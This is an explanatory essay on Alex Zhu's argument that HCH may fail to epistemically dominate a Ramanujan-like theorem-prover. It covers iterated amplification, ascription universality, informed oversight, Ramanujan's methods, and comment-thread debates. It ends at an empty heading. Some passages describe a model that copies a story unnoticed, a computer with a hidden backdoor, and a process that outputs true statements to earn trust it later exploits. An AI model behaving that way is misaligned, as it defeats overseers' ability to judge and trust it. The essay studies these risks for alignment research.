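# Alex Zhu's "Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?" and the limits of breaking reasoning into parts

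## HCH and what it means to dominate another reasoner

In early 2019 Alex Zhu published a short post, *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, on the web forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. HCH is an idealized way of answering questions that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016. A person answers with help from copies of the same person, who can consult further copies. Zhu doubted that people who must put all their reasoning into words could reproduce the intuitions behind the work of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, and so doubted that HCH has a property Christiano called ascription universality.

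### A tree of people with fifteen minutes each

Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* defines HCH using a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Asking it therefore amounts to asking a copy of Hugh, who can in turn ask further copies. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Suppose a city must choose between two designs for a transit system. Hugh has fifteen minutes and may ask two questions. He asks which design would serve passengers better and which would cost less. The copy of Hugh who receives the cost question also has fifteen minutes and two questions, and asks about construction and about maintenance. The copy who receives the construction question might ask what comparable projects cost and how this one differs from them. Answers come back up the tree, and at each level Hugh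 or a copy combines two of them into one.

The number of people doubles at every level. With ten levels below Hugh, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 people, and at fifteen minutes each they do about 512 hours of work, or nearly thirteen working weeks. One person who spent that long on transit would slowly get a feel for the subject, but nobody in the tree does. Each copy has only a question, the knowledge Hugh started with, and two short answers, and anything it comes to understand in its fifteen minutes is lost unless it manages to write it down.

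Because Christiano's definition has no bottom level, it can fail to settle on one answer. If Hugh always passed a question on unchanged and repeated whatever came back, every possible answer would satisfy the definition. A commenter on Christiano's post built the tree from the bottom up instead. Level zero predicts what the person would say, each later level predicts the output of the arrangement before it, and HCH is the limit of the series. No one could reach that limit, since it takes infinitely many rounds of training. For most purposes, it is enough to give the tree a budget, which caps the total work the people in it may do.

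### Training a model to stand in for the tree

Since 2,046 copies of Hugh aren't available, iterated amplification is meant to train a machine-learning model that answers roughly as the tree would. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses Amplifyᴴ(X) to denote a human H working with several copies of a model X. The human splits a question into subquestions, X answers them, and the human composes a final answer. X then learns to predict the team's answers, the human gets the improved X as an assistant, and the cycle repeats.

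In the transit example, the first model learns to answer as Hugh would alone. Hugh with two calls to that model does the work of a tree with one level below the top, and a second model learns to imitate the result. After ten rounds of training, Hugh with two calls to the latest model does the work of all 2,047 people, provided that training copied each stage faithfully. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes *imitative amplification*, the variant that trains only by imitation, as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), a human answering with access to M. HCH is the ideal that this process would approach if nothing went wrong.

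Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path in a graph or applying a permutation many times over. The permutation problem is easy to divide, because applying a permutation 2k times is the same as applying it k times and then another k times. Their models learned all five tasks almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, and needed tens of thousands of sample decompositions where ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of worked examples. But a hand-written algorithm divided the problems in place of the human, and the researchers say explicitly that the experiments don't address whether people can divide interesting real problems.

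They also point out that the finished model need not work like the tree. Training uses only the questions and answers, not the tree that produced them, so the model may learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage, because solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient. But then a scheme built on explicit reasoning, divided into parts, may produce a model that reasons in neither way and still has to be supervised.

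Factored cognition is the assumption that hard thinking can be divided into parts. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a nonprofit that studied the question, asks the reader to imagine working for fifteen minutes and delegating up to a hundred tasks to fast copies of themselves, each with fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants of its own. The optimistic hypothesis is that sophisticated learning and reasoning break down into many small, mostly independent tasks, so that little or nothing would be beyond this arrangement's abilities.

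Amplification needs less than epistemic dominance to start. Christiano and colleagues note that if ten copies of a model working together do ten percent better than one, the single model can still learn from the team. Supervising a model is more demanding, because a team that does slightly better on average may still lack a crucial piece of information that the model has. Ascription universality is Christiano's attempt to define what a team would have to know to avoid this.

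### Ascribing beliefs to a computation

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) compares the beliefs of a question-answering system A, such as HCH, with those of an arbitrary computation C, such as a chess program or a trained neural network. This comparison requires both A and C to have beliefs.

A's beliefs are whatever it reports when asked in a fixed language L, such as English with arbitrarily long compound terms. If HCH answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes, then it believes there probably are. This method would fail for a system that lied or spoke only Spanish, but people intend to consult A, so the useful beliefs are the ones it can report.

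C may have no language, or may be hiding something, so Christiano allows any reasonable procedure for ascribing beliefs to it. For example, one can assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out what it must believe about the value of a pawn for its moves to make sense. One can also observe that a program outputs 1 for a certain number and would have output 0 had the number been composite, and conclude that the program "knows" the number is prime. The meaning of "would have" is unclear here, since a prime could not have been composite, and Christiano does not know whether the idea can be made precise. One can also ascribe beliefs to a part of the program. These procedures will often disagree, and A has to compete with every set of beliefs that any of them yields.

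Christiano calls this the most informal step in the definition and says the biggest source of informality is the meaning of "reasonable". The idea is that the interpreting procedure must not supply the knowledge itself. For example, a program that prints "true" for every input is right about many theorems, but only an interpreter who already knew which statements were theorems could turn its output into mathematical knowledge. A commenter objected that outputs alone cannot determine what an imperfectly rational agent believes, so the interpreter is prescribing beliefs. This would be a serious problem if the definition required a single correct set of beliefs, but Christiano, answering a different question in the same thread, denied assuming any fact of the matter about what a system believes. Silly ascriptions don't make the test harder either. Someone could say that an adding machine has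 views on what pleases God without making it harder for A to dominate, because C is hard to dominate only where it does actual work that makes its beliefs accurate.

### Two forecasts, 0.9 and 0.2

The next problem is to say when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. It would be natural to require greater accuracy on every question, but no reasoner could meet that standard. Someone who sees dark clouds and raises the chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.6 has learned something true, and on a day that stays dry has moved in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore defines the relation through the trust of an observer. Beliefs 𝔼¹ dominate beliefs 𝔼², from the point of view of an observer with beliefs 𝔼, if

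𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ.

𝔼 stands for an expectation, a best estimate given what someone believes, and X is the thing to estimate. If X is 1 when some event happens and 0 when it does not, its expectation is the probability of the event. 𝔼¹[X] and 𝔼²[X] are the two reasoners' estimates. The observer may not know these in advance, which is why the right-hand side puts 𝔼 around 𝔼¹[X]. The vertical bar means "given that". Φ is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, which can be pictured as two infinite tables with an estimate for every quantity. Christiano glosses "nice" as roughly "simple to define" plus a topological condition (openness in the product topology). This condition means that whenever Φ holds, a finite number of table entries, read to finite precision, are enough to confirm it.

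Let X be 1 if the first transit design stays within its cost estimate and 0 otherwise. HCH supplies 𝔼¹, a trained model supplies 𝔼², and the observer is the engineer who built both. Let Φ be the information that HCH's forecast is between 0.89 and 0.91 and the model's is between 0.19 and 0.21. Given Φ, the engineer expects HCH's forecast to be about 0.9, which is the right-hand side. The left-hand side is the engineer's own probability that the design stays within its estimate, and dominance requires this to be about 0.9 too. The engineer can't average the two forecasts and say 0.55. If the engineer would say 0.6, because the model was trained on thousands of construction projects and might have picked up something useful, then HCH does not dominate the model relative to the engineer.

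The equation must hold for every Φ, including "the two forecasts differ by more than a half" and properties that mention the model's opinions on a hundred other subjects. In betting terms, if HCH sets the odds, the engineer expects that nobody can profit on average by looking up the model's beliefs and betting whenever they differ from HCH's. HCH has already taken into account any useful information in the model's beliefs, though it may still be unsure or wrong.

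Christiano was not certain that this is exactly the right condition. When X concerns the behaviour of 𝔼¹ or 𝔼² themselves, a careless choice of Φ leads to self-referential paradox. Dominance also depends on how a reasoner arrives at its estimates. If two programs print the same number, one after a long calculation and the other because somebody typed it in, an observer who knows only how they work may sensibly trust the first but not the second.

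### Whose trust counts

Because 𝔼 appears in the definition, a system can dominate a computation from one person's point of view but not from another's. Christiano says that a debate judged by Paul may be universal from Paul's perspective, but one judged by Alice cannot be unless Paul believes Alice knows everything he knows. If the observer has just thought of a random number and X is that number, the equation fails for any 𝔼¹ formed without that information.

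A commenter who raised this case proposed a weaker condition, that once the observer knows 𝔼¹[X], further facts about the two sets of beliefs should not change the observer's estimate of X. Christiano replied with a counterexample in which the observer has seen a coin land heads but 𝔼¹ has not. 𝔼¹ knows that one quantity is 1 and a second is 0, and the observer knows neither. X is the first quantity if the coin landed heads and the second if it landed tails, so 𝔼¹ estimates X at 0.5. An observer who also learns what 𝔼¹ believes about the first quantity can put X at 1. The amended condition therefore fails, as the original did, unless 𝔼¹ knows about the coin.

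Christiano expected that a person who might receive any input would sometimes behave badly, so he imagined restricting each person in the HCH tree to a small, safe range of inputs. But people have some knowledge that they can use only on large inputs, and the restricted tree loses it. The tree is then not universal from the point of view of an ordinary person who has that knowledge, so it has to be judged from a less informed perspective. In the comments, Christiano thought this was probably good enough to feel safe, but the person questioning him thought the sensible default was not to trust a perspective less informed than one's own. Christiano called the dependence on 𝔼 an artifact of this definition and hoped to replace it with a direct account of justified belief, though he conceded that philosophers had worked on very similar problems without getting far enough.

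### How much larger the tree has to be

No fixed system A can dominate every computation, since some computations will have more sophisticated beliefs than A. Christiano therefore considers a family of systems, A[C], whose resources grow with the computation C that each must dominate. The family is ascription universal, relative to an observer 𝔼 and a language L, if for every computation C the beliefs that A[C] states in L dominate the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C.

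In the idealized version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. Christiano has in mind perfectly optimized procedures, such as max-HCH, in which each answer is the one a person with further help would rate most highly, or a debate between two flawless AI debaters before a human judge. In the practical version, optimization is limited, but A[C] may also use C as a hint. For example, if C is the training of a neural network, the people in the tree might consult the training data and use interpretability tools to extract information from the network's internal workings. Christiano did not expect any practical system to be universal unless its idealized counterpart was, and thought that even then the practical ones would need further ideas.

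A[C] should be only slightly more powerful than C, just as a universal computer can run any other computer's program with a modest slowdown. In a 2019 companion post, *Universality and consequentialism within HCH*, Christiano puts this in terms of budgets. He assumes that HCH with a budget of kN dominates any computation that HCH could simulate with a budget of N, where k is small. This assumption later drew criticism. A comment on *Towards formalizing universality* gives the aim as a constant k greater than 1, either for max-HCH against a smaller max-HCH, or for HCH with helpful advice against a smaller HCH without it.

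Suppose the 2,047 people in the earlier example could just manage to carry out a program by hand. If k is 2, a tree with one more level, or 4,095 people, knows everything that anyone could reasonably say the program knows. If k is 4, two more levels are enough. If the required budget grew as N² instead, the tree would need over four million people. N measures how much human work it would take to run the program, so for a neural network N is enormous even before it is multiplied by k.

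The companion post also shows why k should be small. Christiano worried that harmful patterns of reasoning might arise and spread in a very large tree, and proposed having HCH check its own transcripts. If a run with budget N fails in this way with probability ε, a checker with budget kN fails with probability about kε, and a majority of three independent checks fails with probability on the order of (kε)². If ε is one in a million and k is 10, this is about one in ten billion. If k is 1,000, it is about one in a million, which is no better than the unchecked run.

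### Why amplification needs this property

Christiano believed that whether iterated amplification produces an aligned model, one that does what its users want, depends largely on whether HCH is ascription universal. The main reason is informed oversight, the problem of giving an overseer enough of a model's knowledge to judge the model's behaviour correctly. For example, a model asked to write an original story might copy one from an obscure book. An overseer who has not read the book will reward the model for the copied story. An overseer who dominates the model will know that the story was copied, because the model knows it.

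The definition gives a short argument for this. Let U(a) be the true value of an action a, and let the overseer reward each action with its own estimate of U(a). A model that seeks reward picks action a₁ over a₂ when the overseer's estimate for a₁ is higher. Put X = U(a₁) − U(a₂) in the dominance equation. An observer who learns that the overseer's estimate of X is positive must also expect X to be positive, whatever they learn about the model's beliefs. The observer therefore expects the model to have chosen the better action. The argument assumes that the model pursues the reward, which may stop being true in situations unlike its training.

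An overseer with less knowledge than the model also cannot reward good actions whose benefits only the model can foresee. Training then discourages the model from using its extra knowledge, which makes it less competitive than models that people train with less care.

All of this concerns what the observer expects, and Christiano accepts that it doesn't guarantee what will happen. If C designs a computer with a hidden backdoor that will work, a dominating A[C] should know about it. But C may still get lucky with an assumption that A[C] considered silly. A search through a great many computations may well find one that is lucky in this way, so Christiano requires A to dominate the whole process, including the search.

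## Zhu's argument and the example of Ramanujan

Zhu needed an example of a reasoner who knows a great deal but cannot say how, and Ramanujan has that reputation. He was born in southern India in 1887, taught himself most of his early mathematics, and filled notebooks with formulas before he died at 32. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* quotes at length from his Wikipedia biography, which credits him with nearly 3,900 results, almost all since proved correct. The biography also reports that he attributed his ability to his family's goddess and had visions of scrolls covered with mathematics. Zhu's own argument takes up three short paragraphs.

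### Four premises and a concession

Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. If HCH is ascription universal, it can epistemically dominate an AI theorem-prover that reasons much as Ramanujan did.
2. To dominate that prover, HCH must be able to replicate the intuitions that produced Ramanujan's results.
3. HCH reasons by breaking problems down explicitly, in words.
4. Explicit verbal breakdowns probably can't replicate those intuitions, since no mathematician after Ramanujan has reasoned in his style.

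If all four are true, HCH is probably not universal. The first follows from the definition, because a universal family must dominate every computation, given suitable resources. Zhu was less sure of the second, and said it was "perhaps" an error to believe that dominance requires replication. This doubt is reasonable, because the definition concerns only whose estimates an observer would trust. The argument is also tentative because Zhu reports having no intuition for why verbal breakdowns should be able to do what Ramanujan did, which is weaker than having a reason why they could not.

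Zhu also concedes that explicit breakdowns are good enough to verify Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have verified most of them. HCH is well suited to checking a written proof, because many people can each check a few lines, but someone has to find the proof first. Bruce Berndt, a mathematician at the University of Illinois, has spent most of his career proving the entries in Ramanujan's notebooks. He told Dixit (2024), in *Fifty Golden Years with Ramanujan*, that one chapter took him over a year and that a former student had to supply the last three proofs. The main notebooks took more than twenty years and the help of many graduate students. The "lost notebook", a further set of papers, took Berndt and George Andrews another twenty. These people had years of training and could stay with a problem for months, so their success doesn't show that people with fifteen minutes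 each could have found the same proofs.

### The house-number puzzle

Zhu quotes a passage about a puzzle that a friend, P. C. Mahalanobis, put to Ramanujan. On a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, the house numbers on one side of house x add up to the same total as those on the other side. The task is to find n and x when n is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When Mahalanobis asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said that on hearing the problem "I knew that the answer was a continued fraction". He said he then asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

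The mathematics is short. The house numbers to the left of x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to the right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting the two sums equal and moving the x terms to one side gives

x² = n(n + 1)/2.

Multiplying by 8 turns the right-hand side into 4n² + 4n, which is one less than (2n + 1)². Therefore

(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1.

This is a Pell equation, which has the form a² − Db² = 1, where D is a fixed whole number that is not a perfect square and the unknowns a and b are whole numbers. With a = 2n + 1 and b = 2x, the equation becomes a² − 2b² = 1. Dividing by b² gives (a/b)² = 2 + 1/b², so a/b must be very close to √2.

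Continued fractions are the standard way to find such fractions. Because √2 = 1 + 1/(1 + √2), one can keep replacing the √2 on the right with the whole expression, and get

√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …))).

Stopping after one term, two terms and so on gives fractions called convergents: 1/1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408, ... The convergent after p/q is (p + 2q)/(p + q), and the value of p² − 2q² alternates between −1 and 1. Every second convergent therefore solves the equation, and the equation has no other solutions in positive whole numbers.

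| Convergent a/b | Number of houses, n = (a − 1)/2 | House, x = b/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 17/12 | 8 | 6 |
| 99/70 | 49 | 35 |
| 577/408 | 288 | 204 |
| 3363/2378 | 1,681 | 1,189 |

The only solution between 50 and 500 is n = 288, where the house numbers on each side of number 204 add up to 20,706. Someone who tried one street length after another would find this answer and stop, but the continued fraction gives the whole infinite list of solutions.

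### How quickly an expert could see it

A commenter on Zhu's post thought that talk of sudden, inexplicable flashes of insight was exaggerated. An experienced mathematician knows the formula for 1 + 2 + … + t and that t(t + 1) is nearly a square, since 4t(t + 1) = (2t + 1)² − 1. A puzzle relating two such sums should therefore reduce to something like Pell's equation. The commenter thought an expert could see this within sixty seconds and then get from Pell's equation to continued fractions in a fifth of a second.

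The commenter's first sketch was slightly wrong because it set the sum up to and including house x equal to half the total, which leads to a² − 2b² = −1. But the solutions to this equation come from the same continued fraction, using the other half of its convergents. An expert can therefore know what kind of answer to expect before getting the details right, and Ramanujan described his thoughts in this order.

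Nobody timed any mathematicians, so the sixty seconds are a guess, but a plausible one. Pell's equation is a classic problem that Fermat, Euler, Lagrange and Dirichlet all studied (Quanta Magazine, 2022). The puzzle Mahalanobis picked also happened to come from Ramanujan's best subject, continued fractions. G. H. Hardy, the Cambridge mathematician who brought Ramanujan to England, wrote in his obituary for the Royal Society, *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*, that Ramanujan's formal mastery of continued fractions was beyond that of any other mathematician in the world.

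### How Ramanujan worked

The same obituary tells how Hardy visited Ramanujan when he was ill and remarked that his taxi's number, 1729, seemed rather dull. Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). The commenter quoted an account of Berndt's view that this was not a flash of insight, because Ramanujan had written the fact in a notebook before he came to Cambridge. Hardy then asked about fourth powers. Ramanujan thought for a moment and said that he could see no obvious example and that the first one must be very large. A good mathematician could make that estimate by ordinary reasoning.

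Berndt told Hema Vijay of *The Hindu* that he thought every one of the theorems "was worked out, and not devised in a flash". Ramanujan did much of his work on a slate because he could hardly afford paper, so most of it is lost. He had also learned from a book that tersely listed thousands of results, and Wolfram notes in *Who Was Ramanujan?* that his first letter to Hardy looks much the same. He sometimes withheld his methods deliberately. When Hardy asked for proofs, Ramanujan answered that his theory made 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … equal to −1/12, and that Hardy would direct him to the lunatic asylum if he explained it. The absence of derivations is therefore poor evidence that Ramanujan could not have given them.

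But Hardy, who knew Ramanujan well, did think he had trouble giving them. He wrote that Ramanujan arrived at his results by a mix of reasoning, intuition and generalizing from examples, and was "entirely unable to give any coherent account" of the process. In the same obituary, Hardy rejected the idea that Ramanujan had a special secret. He said he believed, though without any confidence, that all mathematicians think "at bottom, in the same kind of way".

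Hardy also wrote that Ramanujan worked from numerical examples far more than most modern mathematicians did, and found all his congruences for partitions this way. A partition is a way of writing a number as a sum, so 4 has five partitions: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. The number 9 has 30 partitions and 14 has 135. Ramanujan discovered that the number of partitions is a multiple of five for 4, 9, 14 and every fifth number after that. People in an HCH tree could do much of this work by dividing the calculation of a long table among themselves and looking for patterns in it. It is harder to see how they would divide up Ramanujan's feeling for form and the speed with which he changed his hypotheses, which Hardy found startling.

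Some of the results remain puzzling even to people who can prove them. Ramanujan found many modular equations, which are algebraic relations between quantities from the theory of elliptic functions. Each has a whole number called its degree. Berndt told Dixit that he had spent "hours and hours" trying to prove the equations of degree seven and above without modular forms, a later theory Ramanujan did not use. He had to use them in the end, and says he has no idea how Ramanujan argued. He had returned to degree eleven a few months before the interview. Some formulas there suggest that Ramanujan used differential equations, but Berndt could not work out how. In 2001 he had told Rao, in *Prof. Bruce C. Berndt*, about a list of forty other identities. All had been proved, but many only with modular forms, and he and his students were looking for proofs that used only what Ramanujan would have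 known.

Berndt's work comes closest to directly testing Zhu's fourth premise. Skilled people have tried for decades to reconstruct Ramanujan's reasoning explicitly, and for some results they have made no progress. This is better evidence than the reason Zhu gives, that nobody since has shared Ramanujan's style. Bollobás (2016), in *The man who taught infinity*, does say there is "no one remotely like" him in the history of mathematics, though Wolfram describes the mathematician Bill Gosper as "rather Ramanujan-like". But a rare style might only reflect a rare education. Berndt told Vijay that with a European training Ramanujan would have spent his time on proofs and discovered far less. Other mathematicians did get that training, and hardly any of them were trying to think as he did.

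But Berndt's failures don't show that HCH would fail too. He had only the finished formulas and whatever notes survived, and he could not question Ramanujan or observe his thinking. An overseer of an AI theorem-prover could examine the program itself.

### Ordinary expertise is also hard to put into words

The commenter concluded from this that anyone who could imitate modern winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, should be able to imitate Ramanujan. This makes Ramanujan seem less unusual, but it helps HCH only if HCH can imitate the medallists. Zhu had already doubted that in the post, where a parenthesis extends the worry about breaking reasoning down verbally to the reasoning style of any mathematician since Ramanujan.

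The commenter who explained the house-number puzzle wrote that experts spot such connections quickly because they have spent hundreds or thousands of hours on a subject. This gives a reason for the wider worry. The copies of Hugh in the tree can use the intuitions he already has, but none of them has time to develop new ones after the question arrives.

Wolfram gives an example from his own work in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when he generated large numbers of complicated formulas by computer and came to recognize what he calls their "texture". Faced with a difficult integral, he could often guess which functions would appear in the result, and the computer would fill in the details and confirm it. He knew no theorem that justified the guess and could not explain why the result was true. This is one person's recollection, but it fits Zhu's concession, because other people or a machine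 could check the result without having access to the source of the guess.

The derivation above has the same gap. Anyone with school algebra can follow it, and a tree of people could verify each line separately, but it doesn't explain why anyone would think of multiplying by 8. An expert multiplies by 8 because they expect to recognize the result. People without that experience could still find the step by trying many transformations and comparing each result with a list of well-known equations. That search would be small for this puzzle, but nobody knows how large it would have to be for a modular equation of degree eleven.

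### Intuition inside the tree

Zhu's third premise, that HCH works through explicit verbal breakdowns, is true of what the people in the tree pass to one another, but not necessarily of how each person thinks alone. Suppose Hugh is Ramanujan and receives the house-number puzzle. He can answer it by intuition, without asking subquestions or explaining his reasoning, and by definition his answer is HCH's answer.

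The strength of the tree depends on who is in it. A tree of Ramanujans might well match a theorem-prover that reasons as he did, at least on continued fractions, but it would also share his weaknesses. Hardy reports that many of Ramanujan's early results on prime numbers were false as well as badly proved, because he knew almost nothing about functions of a complex variable. He acquired a fair knowledge of them in a few years under Hardy's teaching, but no copy in the tree has that long to learn. A universal HCH would also have to dominate provers whose intuitions no living person has, and choosing the right Hugh can't achieve that.

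Private intuition also depends on how much of the problem each person sees. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an essay on Christiano's scheme, distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, and may read as much of the material as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only messages from a fixed, finite set, and passes anything larger to other copies without looking at it. Christiano restricts inputs to this small, safe range to guard against things like a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, which might corrupt one person, who could then corrupt others.

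The sets of possible inputs are very small. Christiano speculated that 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and 10³⁰ probably would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ two-word phrases, and 10³⁰ inputs allow phrases of about seven words. The house-number puzzle, as Zhu quotes it, is 55 words long, so nobody in a low-bandwidth tree could read it in full. The essay adds that one could record what the person does with every permitted input and replace the person with the resulting lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a vast number of such tables could do some piece of mathematics should also doubt that low-bandwidth HCH could. Zhu's third premise is almost exactly right in such a tree, because there is hardly any room for private intuition.

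The essay reports an explanation by Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's scheme, that such a tree loses some of what people know because some knowledge is implicit. This knowledge helps people when they see a whole task, but they can't understand all of it well enough to divide it into pieces. A translator, for example, does worse when shown a few words at a time. Christiano accepted that the low-bandwidth overseer would lose some abilities of this kind, but thought it would be enough if the system could safely use outside help, such as human translators. The essay concludes that humans first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and that the system learns to reason from that explicit method rather than from humans themselves.

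A reader objected that the contrast is too sharp, because people limited to fifteen minutes must also reason explicitly most of the time. The reply was that the difference is one of degree, and that the less each person sees, the less one can rely on ordinary ideas of what a large group can do. The same reader guessed that explicit reasoning with a very large budget would beat intuition on enough kinds of problem to make the approach worth pursuing. But the reader thought the whole scheme would be in serious trouble if explicit reasoning could not match one person's longer, more intuitive thinking at any budget.

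Christiano had tested a version of this on himself using vision, which is about as hard to put into words as any human ability. In his game, two debaters try to convince a judge about what a picture contains. One says the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then says the left ear is bounded by two lines meeting at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, the only part of the picture the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that amplification could classify images by following the same tree of claims in reverse, from the pixels up.

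Three informal rounds provide little evidence, and working up from single pixels is harder than defending an answer in a debate. The honest debater sees the whole picture, recognizes a cat, and then has to find reasons that a judge can check. People who start from the pixels have nobody to tell them that it is a cat or that they should look at the ears.

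## Whether an overseer must reproduce an intuition in order to trust it

Zhu was least sure of the second premise, that HCH can dominate a prover only by replicating its intuitions. Wei Dai discussed it in the comments on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the prover, working out how and why it finds theorems and then reasoning the same way. Dai found it plausible that HCH could do this, but saw no reason to assume it could do it quickly.

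### The cost of taking a prover apart

Anyone can run a program by following its steps, but understanding it may require disentangling an opaque algorithm and developing new theory to explain why it works. Dai's example was logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. A prover might guide its search with an approximate solution, and HCH would then need a good theory of logical uncertainty to understand what the prover was doing. Dai thought the resources needed could easily grow faster than linearly in N, and perhaps faster than any polynomial in N, whereas Christiano had assumed that kN would be enough.

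If Dai was right, the scheme of having HCH check its own transcripts has a serious problem, because a checker with k times the budget fails about k times as often. Suppose that understanding a computation with budget N takes a budget of N². Checking a run with a budget of a million then takes a million times that budget, so k is a million. If the original run fails with probability one in a million, the checker's estimated failure rate is 1, and the check gives no protection.

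Another commenter suggested a weaker check, in which HCH labels any computation it can't understand within kN steps as problematic, but didn't think Christiano was proposing this. The weaker check would make the budget claim unnecessary for safety. However, HCH would then reject a prover like Ramanujan along with the dangerous computations, and people who skipped the check would still have the prover's theorems.

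### Programming by small nudges

Dai's next comment was about training. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts each of the network's numerical parameters slightly, in the direction that reduces its error. Dai argued that an overseer who understands everything the model is doing is in effect programming it by hand, in small steps from a random starting point. Someone who understood a program that well could probably write it more efficiently by ordinary methods.

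Nobody replied, so on 20 March 2019 Dai put both analogies into a separate post. Dai argued that if both were good, iterated amplification had little hope of being competitive, that is, of performing about as well as less careful methods with similar resources. Programming by nudges should perform worse than freer kinds of programming, such as having AI systems design and write more advanced ones. Those presumably perform worse than machine learning without safety constraints, since otherwise machine learning would not be the standard to beat.

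Christiano answered that the overseer has to understand what facts the model "knows", which is less than understanding everything it does. He gave the example of linear regression, which might predict house prices from floor area and age by choosing the coefficients that give the smallest total squared error on past sales. Christiano thought linear regression probably "knows" nothing that its user doesn't, yet running it is much easier than designing a linear model by hand. Training can therefore save a lot of work even when the resulting model contains no hidden knowledge, so "the overseer knows what the model knows" does not imply "the overseer might as well write the model".

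It is less clear whether the example extends to neural networks. A regression has one coefficient for each named variable, so anyone can read off how much an extra square metre adds to the price. A neural network's parameters have no such labels, and Dai asked whether anyone could extract the network's knowledge on a modest budget.

### Trust from a track record

Christiano replied that a universal reasoner may use an intuition "because it works". If people keep finding proofs of the prover's conjectures, the people in HCH can ask how often the prover has been right, as an ordinary subquestion, and trust the next conjecture accordingly. None of them has to see the theorem as Ramanujan would have. The second premise is therefore too strong for claims that people can check.

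HCH must do more when the intuition also suggests facts that the track record can't confirm. In Christiano's example, someone might come to trust Ramanujan's sense of why a theorem is true by checking the theorem against a proof, while the same intuition also suggests many other facts that nobody can verify.

*Towards formalizing universality* uses an image classifier to explain why HCH can't ignore these facts. A computation searches for a simple program that labels old photographs correctly, then runs it on a new photograph. It outputs only "dog", but it may have detected a curve typical of dogs along the way. Because the program works, an observer expects its finding about the curve to be accurate too, so HCH has to know about the curve to dominate the computation.

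Christiano thought a track record could also support some unchecked claims. Suppose HCH starts out thinking that "the prover's statements are true" is more probable than "its statements are true only in the cases I can check". It will still favour the first hypothesis after a run of successes. By Bayes' rule, the new odds between two hypotheses are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each. Twenty successes are strong evidence that the prover isn't flipping coins, because coin flips would get all twenty right only about one time in a million. But every success was certain under both of HCH's hypotheses, so the ratio is 1. If the odds were 10 to 1 at the start, they are still 10 to 1 after any number of successes, and the probability that the prover can be trusted on unchecked claims stays at 10/11, or about 91%.

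Dai objected that the bad hypothesis could end up with a probability of almost 50%, which seems unsafe in a scheme that has to depend on such judgements many times. Even if each process is sound with probability 10/11, or about 91%, the probability that twenty independent processes are all sound is only (10/11)²⁰, or about 15%. For a 99% chance that all twenty are sound, HCH would need odds of about 2,000 to 1 on each. If HCH instead relied on a single process twenty times, the probability that it is sound would still be 91%.

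Christiano asked where the 50% came from. A preference for simple hypotheses could justify better odds, since the hypothesis "true only in the cases I can check" has to include a description of what the person can check. If each extra bit of description halves the prior probability, eleven extra bits give odds of 2,048 to 1. But nobody knows how to count those bits for a real process.

Christiano also replied that a process that is right only where someone checks it is probably not catastrophic. A prover like this would supply some false conjectures. The process becomes catastrophic only if it is optimizing to push the system off course. For example, it might have goals of its own and output true statements to earn trust that it will later exploit. HCH can dominate such a process only by knowing about this plan, which the process's outputs don't reveal.

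This reply makes most errors less serious but no less likely. The track record is also useless in the dangerous case, because a deceptive process that waits to act has the same record as an honest one, so HCH still has to examine the process's internal workings.

Dai asked whether the overseer then had to understand only enough to be sure the model was not doing something malign. Christiano said the requirement did not depend on a notion of "malign", and repeated that the overseer needed to have the facts the model has. He conceded that there was a lot of "fuzziness" here and called it one of the most important places to tighten the definition.

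### Finding a formula and checking it

Finding a formula can take far more computation than checking it. Suppose a formula is a string of twelve symbols from an alphabet of 32. There are 32¹² such strings, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. Testing one numerically takes almost no time, but a computer that tested a billion every second would need about 36 years to try them all, and each additional symbol would multiply that time by 32.

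*Towards formalizing universality* describes an idealized version of HCH that rates how informative a string of advice would be and answers the question with the help of the best-rated string. A perfect optimizer finds that string among all strings about as long as the prover's own description, so the people in the tree don't have to think of the formula themselves, as long as they can recognize its value. Zhu's doubt about generating intuitions in words has much less force against this version. The people in the tree must still prefer correct advice to advice that is merely persuasive, which is hard when a long argument contains an error that nobody can locate (the problem of obfuscated arguments).

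No practical system can ignore the compute needed to search 10¹⁸ candidates, but a practical overseer has the prover and can ask it for formulas. The remaining difficulty is finding out what other information the prover has.

### Alien reasoning

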